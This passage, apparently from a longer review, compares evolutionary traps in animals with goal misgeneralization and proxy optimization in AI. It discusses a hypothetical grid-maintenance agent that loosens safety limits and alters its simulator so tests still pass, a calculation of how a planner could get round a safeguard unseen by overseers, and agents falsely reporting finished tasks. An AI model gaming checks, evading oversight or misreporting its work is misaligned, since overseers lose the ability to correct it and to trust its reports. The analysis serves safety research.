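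The calculation doesn't require internal search. An insect that turns towards the most strongly polarizing surface in view will make the same mistakes as one that evaluates each surface in turn. To test whether search raises the error rate, an experimenter would therefore have to give reflexive and searching animals the same number of options.

Search can also include a check that removes lures. Suppose the animal smells each object before comparing them, which lets it reject 90 per cent of lures and no genuine objects. Undetected lures then make up 0.5 per cent of what it meets. If it compares 20 objects, its error rate falls from 64 to 9.5 per cent, still nearly twice the 5 per cent rate of an animal that takes the first object without smelling it. The check would have to catch about 95 per cent of lures to bring the rate down to 5 per cent. An animal that compares more options needs a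 better way to evaluate them just to avoid making more mistakes.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a similar check in agents that generate possible targets and plan how to reach them. Part of the agent estimates whether a target is feasible and can reject bad ones. The paper argues that better estimates should reduce both goal misgeneralization and capability failure by making the agent less likely to favour problematic targets. This argument is about the design, and the paper was not intended as a study of goal misgeneralization. A target can also be feasible but wrong, as asphalt is for a mayfly, which can reach it easily.

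### When learning helps an animal escape

An animal without internal search can still improve its choices by trial and error. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) divides this process into four steps. The animal has to perceive a cue, respond to it, experience the outcome and adjust its behaviour. Learning fails if any step is missing. An animal can't adjust after a fatal mistake, or after a choice it makes only once. Some animals also leave before the outcome, as a frog may have left the pond where she laid her eggs by the time it dries up and her tadpoles die.

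Australian freshwater crocodiles show how much the feedback matters. Like northern quolls, many have died from eating poisonous cane toads as the toads spread, and some populations have fallen by more than 70 per cent. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, put out 2,395 baits made from toad carcasses in four gorge systems. They removed the poisonous parts and injected lithium chloride, the chemical that Adams used to put rats off their food.

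On the first and last days of each five-day trial, the researchers also hung pieces of chicken beside the toads. The crocodiles quickly learned to leave the toads but kept eating the chicken, so they were not leaving the toads because they were full. After live toads arrived, many crocodiles died at a site without baits, but not at nearby sites with them. Only one site was untreated, so other differences between the sites may explain part of this result. Still, the crocodiles had been able to learn all along but had lacked a warning they could survive.

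Insects can learn to avoid lures too. Some orchids attract male insects by imitating females, and *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* notes that most of these males soon learn to avoid the site, so researchers who use the flowers as bait have to keep moving them. It would be worth testing whether a male jewel beetle that has mounted one bottle avoids the next.

This learning works less well when the lures vary. *Generalization Mediates Sensitivity to Complex Odor Features in the Honeybee* describes male solitary bees that learn to avoid an orchid's mixture of scents but can then be deceived by another flower on the same stem with a different mixture. *A cognitive analysis of deceptive pollination* reports an experiment in which stingless bees learned that artificial flowers of one colour contained no food. Given a choice between that colour and a clearly different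 one that was equally unrewarding, they preferred the new one. They also stayed longer in an unrewarding patch if its flowers varied in colour. The bees had learned to avoid a particular lure without finding a more reliable cue to food.

### When better-informed choices do worse

*Trapped by habitat choice* argues that animals that choose a habitat by their own success there should not fall into traps unless they misjudge that success. Genetically fixed preferences, however, can keep a population in a trap for a long time. A study of red-necked grebes in eastern Poland suggests that even animals' accurate judgement of their success can be out of date.

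These grebes are water birds that nest on fish ponds. If farmers stock a pond with tiny young fish, the fish grow during the spring and are the right size when the chicks need food. If farmers stock it with year-old fish, the adults find plenty to eat when they arrive, but the fish are later too big for the chicks and eat much of the chicks' other food. Many broods on such ponds die. The farmers change the stock at irregular intervals, so a good pond can become a bad one by the next year.

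Kloskowski (2021), in *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy*, followed 93 decisions by 53 marked grebes about where to nest the following year. The grebes moved in 12 of 53 cases after nesting on a good pond and in 33 of 40 after nesting on a bad one. Those that left bad ponds seemed to choose their new ponds with some care. Of 16 birds from bad ponds that were seen visiting other ponds late in the season, 13 nested the next year on a pond they had visited. In 25 of the 33 moves from bad ponds, the new pond had been good the previous year.

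Nevertheless, 26 of the 33 moves led to a pond that was bad by the time the birds nested there. About half of the available ponds were good, so a random choice would probably have worked better. Staying might also have been better. In 21 of the 40 cases where grebes started on a bad pond, that pond was good the following year, but the birds ended up on a good pond in only 10. They stayed in only seven of the 40 cases, which is too few to show reliably that staying was the better policy.

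A grebe that inspects several ponds and remembers them until the next year probably does more to evaluate its options than a mayfly does. This method works only if good ponds stay good, as natural lakes presumably did more often. Gathering more information didn't help, because the problem was how the grebes used it. This is field evidence for the possibility that the lure calculation illustrates, although no one has compared these grebes with others that choose more simply in the same ponds.

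Learning faster is not always better either. *Predator or provider?* models animals that meet both harmless and dangerous people. Animals that give more weight to their latest experience are more likely to end up avoiding everyone. Once they do, they have no more encounters that could teach them that most people are harmless. If dangerous people are rare, the animals have replaced the error of approaching dangerous people with the error of avoiding harmless ones.

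Competing animals can even lose by adjusting correctly. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) analyses a standard model in which animals meet in pairs over food. Each animal is either aggressive or gives way, and two aggressive animals fight. If the food is worth V, a fight does harm C, and a share h of the animals are aggressive, the average animal gains (V − h²C)/2. The stable share of aggressive animals is V/C. With V = 1 and C = 2, half are aggressive and the average gain is 0.25.

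If people make the food more valuable, so that V = 1.5, and the animals carry on as before, the average gain rises to 0.5. If the animals adjust, three quarters become aggressive and the average gain falls to about 0.19. Each animal is then responding as well as it can to what the others do, so none of them has a misgeneralized goal. So a drop in fitness after a change doesn't by itself show that an animal's choices have become less accurate.

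### New situations that search creates

Jewel beetles encountered bottles that people had thrown out of cars. People have also created situations in which their own proxies fail, and contraception is the usual example. Sexual desire was a good proxy for having children as long as sex often led to pregnancy. People understood this connection, imagined having sex without pregnancy, and worked out how to do it.

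Artificial sweeteners are a similar case. John and colleagues describe sweetness as a proxy for nutritional value, which taste receptors assess by how well a molecule fits them. Aspartame fits so well that its effect is about 200 times as strong as ordinary sugar's, but people choose it because they can taste something sweet without consuming many calories. John and colleagues call this "proxy appropriation" because the person gets what they wanted even though the receptors no longer track nutrition. They also point out that one has to specify a goal before calling anything a proxy failure.

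The same is true of contraception. It succeeds for a couple who do not want a child, but by the standard of fitness, the base objective here, it often separates the proxy from what selection favoured. Sweeteners are less clearly a failure even by that standard, since someone who already eats too much sugar may be healthier with fewer calories. Search can create situations in which a proxy fails, but it can also find ways to limit the damage.

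*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* concludes that the most cognitively flexible species are not always the ones that learn to escape. Some animals do use their flexibility to avoid danger, such as primates that deactivate hunters' snares. But the review also counts people's appetite for sugar and fat as an evolutionary trap.

A system can also create a new situation without planning to. The agents in the apple-and-shield game did this by destroying all the monsters, and a simple rule for picking up shields could have had the same effect. Search matters more when it takes many unrewarded steps to reach the new situation, as in developing a contraceptive pill.

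## Does stronger optimization make the consequences worse?

A mayfly that lays all her eggs on a road loses all of them, and no amount of planning could have made her lose more. If stronger optimization makes goal misgeneralization worse, it must do so in some other way. "Worse" can mean at least three things:

- Loss on the base objective is how far a system falls short by the standard that shaped it, such as fitness or reward.
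- Harm to others is damage to people or animals outside the system, whether or not the base objective counts it.
- Resistance to correction is how hard it is to stop or change the system after someone notices the problem.

A mayfly that lays her eggs on asphalt loses all of them, but she harms no one else, and a rough coating on the asphalt would probably stop her. The claim that optimization strength determines severity therefore needs separate tests for the loss to the animal, the harm to others, and the difficulty of stopping the behavior.

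### A butterfly population that died out

Reflexive behaviour can destroy a whole population. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in a Nevada meadow. The caterpillars traditionally fed on *Collinsia*, a small native plant that often withered before they had finished growing. Cattle ranching had brought in a European weed, *Plantago lanceolata*, which stayed green longer. Caterpillars grew about 18 per cent more slowly on the weed but survived better, so selection favoured females that laid their eggs on it.

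In 1982, about 7 per cent of the females tested preferred the weed. By 1990 about half did, and in 2005 and 2007 all of them did. The change was inherited. When the offspring of females caught in 1983 and 1990 were raised on *Collinsia* in a laboratory, those of the 1990 females still preferred the weed more.

In late 2005 the meadow changed hands and grazing stopped. By March 2007 grass had grown up around 96 per cent of the weeds. Egg-laying sites on these plants were more than 7°C cooler than sites on plants in the open, and this species needs warmth. Searches in 2008, 2009, 2010 and 2012 found no butterflies. *Collinsia* still grew on drier ground at the edge of the meadow, where the grass did not crowd it, so the population would probably have survived if some females had kept using that plant.

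The researchers infer the cause of the extinction from similar cases in other butterflies, and they had only one population to study. They write that the case fits no published definition of an evolutionary trap, because the weed at first raised the butterflies' fitness. But it fits the pattern of goal misgeneralization well. While cattle grazed, preferring the weed increased fitness, and there were no ungrazed years in which selection could act against the preference. When the grazing stopped, the females kept the preference and still laid their eggs competently, but in the wrong place.

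They probably did so without search. Singer and Parmesan (2019), in *Butterflies embrace maladaptation and raise fitness in colonizing novel host*, describe how a female of this species lays her eggs:

1. She sees a suitable-looking plant and lands on it.
2. She tastes it with her front feet.
3. If the taste is right, she moves to a certain height above the ground, which differs between populations.
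4. She feels for a suitable spot with the tip of her abdomen and lays a clutch.

In one Californian population, female butterflies had evolved to lay their eggs at the base of the plant *Pedicularis*. After loggers cleared patches of forest, some began to use *Collinsia* instead. They tasted it, dropped to the ground and felt around for a base that this plant does not have. Some laid their eggs under logs. This looks like a chain of reflexes, although no one has tested these butterflies for planning.

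The Californian butterflies also disappeared from the clearings after about 20 years. In an experiment there in 2002 and 2003, researchers let local females lay eggs on *Collinsia*. Of the 84 groups of eggs or caterpillars they followed, 57 died out, 51 of them because the plant had died. The local females preferred ageing plants. Butterflies brought in from a population adapted to *Collinsia* preferred younger ones, and the offspring of these butterflies survived best. The species survived in the area because females in the uncut forest still used *Pedicularis*, whereas in Nevada every female had come to depend on a single plant species. The difference in outcome therefore depended more on how varied the females' preferences were than on how each female chose.

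### When a trap shrinks a population

Most traps do not destroy a population, because it can keep growing if few enough females choose the trap. Suppose each female leaves an average of 1.2 daughters if she lays in a good place and none if she lays in a trap. If 10 per cent of females choose the trap, the population still grows by 8 per cent each generation. If one in six does, it holds steady. If half do, it shrinks by 40 per cent each generation, and only 0.6 per cent remains after ten generations. This calculation ignores the possibility that survivors do better with fewer competitors and that selection spreads any tendency to avoid the trap.

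*Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* uses a computer model to study how parasitoids evolve when a new host species arrives. Parasitoids are insects whose young develop in or on another insect and kill it. The new host can attract them even though their young cannot overcome its defences. The parasitoids may die out, or they may evolve to avoid the new host or to survive in it.

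Field evidence on the final outcome is often missing. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* reports that a North American butterfly lays eggs on garlic mustard, sometimes by preference, but that its caterpillars cannot survive on the plant. The long-term effect on the butterfly's numbers is unknown.

One extinction is still enough to show that total loss on the base objective does not require search. Fitness also cannot fall below zero, so a butterfly that compared a hundred plants before laying its eggs could not have done worse.

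### When competence is worse than chance

A reinforcement-learning agent can score below zero if its reward can be negative. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a computer-controlled partner took the right route, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong route. The agent followed the new partner too and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

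The same agent only got stuck when its view was turned upside down, but when it followed the wrong partner, it moved skilfully from one penalty to the next. Its competence therefore made the result worse. However, following a partner may take very little search, and no one tested how this agent chose its path.

Another of their agents did the most damage partway through learning. It earned rewards by chopping down trees in small grids that usually held about ten each. The more trees were left, the faster new ones grew. The agent learned continuously, and the researchers never reset its surroundings. At first it moved at random and rarely cut a tree, so it did little damage. As it got better at chopping, it cut down every tree in most of its grids and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees alone when few remained, and both the trees and the rewards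 recovered.

The agent thus did more damage midway through training than it did early or late. It recovered only because a few trees could still grow on bare ground. When the researchers prevented this regrowth, the agent wiped out the trees permanently. Further learning can therefore repair a misgeneralized goal only if the agent still has something to learn from after the damage.

### How far a proxy can be pushed

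There is a mathematical argument that a proxy which helps at first can become ruinous if a system pursues it far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

1. The person's utility rises continuously with every attribute, and the proxy rises continuously with every attribute it includes.
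2. The attributes compete for limited resources.
3. The robot keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or raises it without limit.
4. Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In mathematical terms, for every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded.
5. At least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

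If the missing attribute can fall far enough, the robot will eventually push utility down to any given level, however bad, or below it. Of all the possible states at or above that level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still raise the score by taking a little from the missing attribute and giving it to one the proxy includes. The highest proxy scores must therefore belong to states below that level.

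For example, suppose the robot divides ten units between A and B. The true value is ln A + ln B, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before, while the proxy is A alone.

| A | B | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.61 |

The first three units the robot moves increase the value, and the next three undo the gain. After that the value keeps falling, without limit as B approaches zero. The proxy rises throughout, so it does not show the decline.

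The result depends heavily on how far B can fall. If B can't drop below 3, the robot stops at A = 7 with a value of 3.04, which is better than where it started. If B can't drop below 1, the worst result is 2.20. Many wrong proxies may do limited damage because the things they leave out are hard to use up.

The theorem does not directly support the claim that search makes outcomes worse because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out, it holds whatever algorithm the robot uses. A machine that moved a hundredth of B to A every minute, without searching, would also drive B towards zero. Search matters to the third assumption, because a weak system may stop before B gets close to zero. A system that stalls at five units each of A and B has the same faulty proxy but only improves the outcome.

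The proxy in this example omits half of what matters, but a much smaller error can also be serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent whose proxy gives some reward for a means as well as for the end it serves. In its example, staying at the means earns an average of a twentieth of the end's reward per step. If the agent can reach the end only once every 100 steps, pursuing the end earns just a hundredth of that reward per step, so a good optimizer never pursues it. The agents that gathered useless keys in the maze made a milder version of this mistake, since they did eventually open the chests.

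### Changing the search and keeping the proxy

The best test of the severity claim would hold a proxy fixed and vary only how hard a system searches. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) comes close. It uses simulated robots with a built-in planner that samples possible action sequences and rates them with a scorer. When the planner searches harder, it relies more heavily on the highest-rated sequences. Some scorers learned from people's choices between pairs of examples, others learned from artificial labels, and a perfect scorer used the true reward.

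| Task | Scorer | True return with weaker search | With harder search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running "cheetah" | Learned from people | 480 | 262 |
| Running "cheetah" | Perfect | 884 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper | Learned from people | 468 | 356 |
| One-legged hopper | Perfect | 575 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer | 500 artificial labels | 707 | 504 |
| Opening a drawer | 2,000 artificial labels | 899 | 948 |
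| Sliding a plate | 500 artificial labels | 950 | 436 |
| Sliding a plate | 2,000 artificial labels | 977 | 319 |

The clearest results come from the cheetah, where harder search helped when the scorer was right and hurt when it was slightly wrong. Harder search made the hopper do worse even with the perfect scorer, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed falls that would happen later. Harder search can therefore also magnify the effects of a short planning horizon, which is a different fault from a wrong goal. In a window-opening task, harder search helped with every learned scorer.

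The scorer trained on people's choices was the most accurate on examples outside its training data, at 97 per cent, but it was the worst to plan with. A proxy can therefore score nearly all ordinary cases correctly and still be wrong on the unusual ones that a search finds.

But stronger search often improves results. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compared narrow and wide searches by a planner that used the same score for both. In a task that required pushing a T-shaped block into place, a single plan succeeded in 12.5 per cent of episodes with the narrow search and 67.4 per cent with the wide one. The score was evidently a good enough guide over the range that the wider search covered.

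These results fit the pattern in the ten-unit example, where pursuing a proxy helps up to a point. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a similar finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimized AI systems against a learned model of human preferences. The learned model's score kept rising while true performance peaked and then fell. They measured "true performance" with a second, fixed model that stood in for people, so the experiment does not show where the peak would be with human judges.

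In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the proxy, and in the planning studies they also supplied the planner. The results show what search does with a faulty objective, whatever its origin. No one has yet run such an experiment with a goal that an agent acquired by misgeneralizing.

### Why a little pressure can help and a lot can ruin

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical account of this pattern. They consider an agent that judges its actions only by their outcomes, and judges those outcomes by an imperfect proxy. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe, and catastrophe results from extraordinary competence. For example, an untrained humanoid robot would fall over and lie there, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective.

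They also prove that, under a further condition, some proxy with limited information about what people want will do better than random behaviour if the agent using it is restrained enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. In their model, a number λ sets the optimization pressure. The agent starts with a set of equally likely policies and chooses each with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score).

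A made-up example shows how sharply stronger optimization can worsen the outcome. Out of a million policies, 500,000 do nothing and have a proxy score of 0. Another 499,999 are useful, with a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. The last one exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a proxy score of 3 but a true value of −100.

| Pressure (λ) | Chance of a useful policy | Chance of the ruinous policy | Average true value |
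|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.01% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 95% | 4% | −3.2 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | −99.9 |

Every row uses the same proxy and policies. Moderate pressure mostly shifts the choice from useless policies to useful ones. Strong pressure selects the one policy in a million that scores even higher. As in the earlier calculation with lures, harder selection raises the error rate, but here the error is far more harmful than an ordinary mistake.

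The example assumes that the highest-scoring policy is disastrous, and the case for Marklund and colleagues' conclusion depends on how often this is true. Their main proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is tells the agent nothing about any other. They call this a limitation and extend the result to agents that generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not to more realistic generalization. Their claim about random behaviour also does not extend to reflexes, since the Nevada butterflies' choice of plant was far from random and was disastrous for them.

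### Harm to others and resistance to correction

A reflex links a limited range of cues to a limited range of responses, so it can harm others only where those responses happen to do damage. A planner can consider any action whose results it can predict. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded, by proxy, for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The agent takes both steps to raise its score, and together they put everyone who uses the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

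The second step also makes the agent harder to correct, because the tests were supposed to reveal the problem. If a safeguard lowers the proxy score, a search for higher scores may find a way round it, even if the agent doesn't value its own survival or dislike its overseers. The jumping spider *Portia* shows the same ability on a small scale when it takes a detour to reach its prey, whereas a mayfly has no comparable response to a matt coating on the road.

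Search matters most when a workaround takes several steps. Suppose that getting past a safeguard takes five actions in the right order, with ten options for each and no reward until the end. A system that tried the 100,000 possible sequences one by one in the world would need about 50,000 attempts on average. If an overseer noticed one failed attempt in a hundred, it would notice about 500 before the system succeeded. A planner with an accurate model of the safeguard can test the sequences internally and carry out only the one that works.

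This advantage depends on the accuracy of the model, and a system can get round obstacles in other ways. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without planning it, because selection acts on variants across a huge population. Training could similarly give an agent an evasive habit if evasion earned rewards. In both cases the search happens in the process that shaped the system, so the system's own optimization can be weak. But such a habit works only against obstacles like those the system has met before.

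People can often correct a simple system by changing its surroundings. Parmesan, quoted in the University of Texas at Austin's *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*, recommends combining conservation with traditional land use, including cattle ranching. The butterflies would have done nothing to stop managers from bringing cattle back to the Nevada meadow in time.

Even a system that does not resist correction can do damage before anyone corrects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can avoid the damage in their theorem by regularly updating the proxy or switching the robot off, provided that the robot also avoids wasting resources. In the ten-unit example, someone who checked after each unit moved would stop the robot at five units each of A and B. Someone who first checked after seven units had moved would find nine of A, one of B and a value of 2.20,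 which is lower than at the start. The robot must therefore change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with their ability to change its proxy. A fast reflex can act before people react, but a system usually needs search, or a history of reward for interference, to interfere in a new situation.

So search matters much more for resistance to correction than for loss on the base objective. But the evidence for this is mostly reasoning and hypothetical examples. None of the experiments with a fixed proxy gave the planner an overseer to evade.

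### Do capable models fail consistently?

A system can carry out a long plan for a wrong goal only if it sticks to the plan. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that more intelligent systems may do this less reliably, pointing out that humans are "a hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and changing objectives. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on language models by giving them the same task many times, usually at least 30. They divided each model's error into two parts:

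error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when the model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance.

The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, models were less consistent on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder tasks take more reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent but about equally accurate.

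In one family of models, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path there reliably.

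*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, reveals little about danger. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.04, and a larger one has 0.01 and 0.03. Error-incoherence rises from 20 to 75 per cent, although the larger model has both less bias and less variance. A reply from the paper's side accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment.

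*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result on longer reasoning. A short argument may justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a long one could justify several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it.

The measure also doesn't track how much a system searches. A mayfly that always lands on the most strongly polarizing surface makes the same mistake every time, so nearly all its error is bias. By this measure, it is more coherent than a language model that reasons for an hour. The tasks in the study had clear right answers and no meaningful flaw in the training objective, so the results provide little evidence about models that have learned a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from a flawed training objective would come to dominate as models become more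 capable.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) also found erratic failures in agents from 11 model families. The agents sometimes failed at tasks they could do because they gradually drifted from the sequence of steps that usually worked. On other tasks, they consistently took a wrong path.

Erratic behaviour probably protects against harm that takes many correct steps, but the protection may not last. If one slip ruins a 50-step plan and each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the plan works 36 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it works 95 per cent of the time. Developers are trying to make their models more reliable because useful work also takes many steps, and that reliability would also help a model pursue a wrong goal.

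### Harm without a plan

Many small failures can together do as much harm as one large one. Suppose a simple system makes ten million decisions a day, gets one in a thousand wrong, and does 0.1 units of harm with each error. Its errors add up to 1,000 units a day, as much as a planner would do by causing a single 1,000-unit disaster, though the disaster would attract far more attention.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give recommendation systems as perhaps the clearest real example of harm from a misaligned proxy. These systems often rank posts and videos by predicted engagement, which contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization. Unlike a reflex, a ranking system compares options, but it need not plan beyond the next screen. Its owners may also resist attempts to correct it if engagement brings in advertising revenue.

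An AI agent's false report also hides a problem from the people who could fix it, whether or not the agent planned to deceive anyone. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that often reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still answered each new person who addressed it.

Scale is especially dangerous when every copy of a system has the same proxy, because the copies then fail together. The Nevada butterflies failed this way once they all preferred the same plant. Combining the copies' answers would not help much. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.
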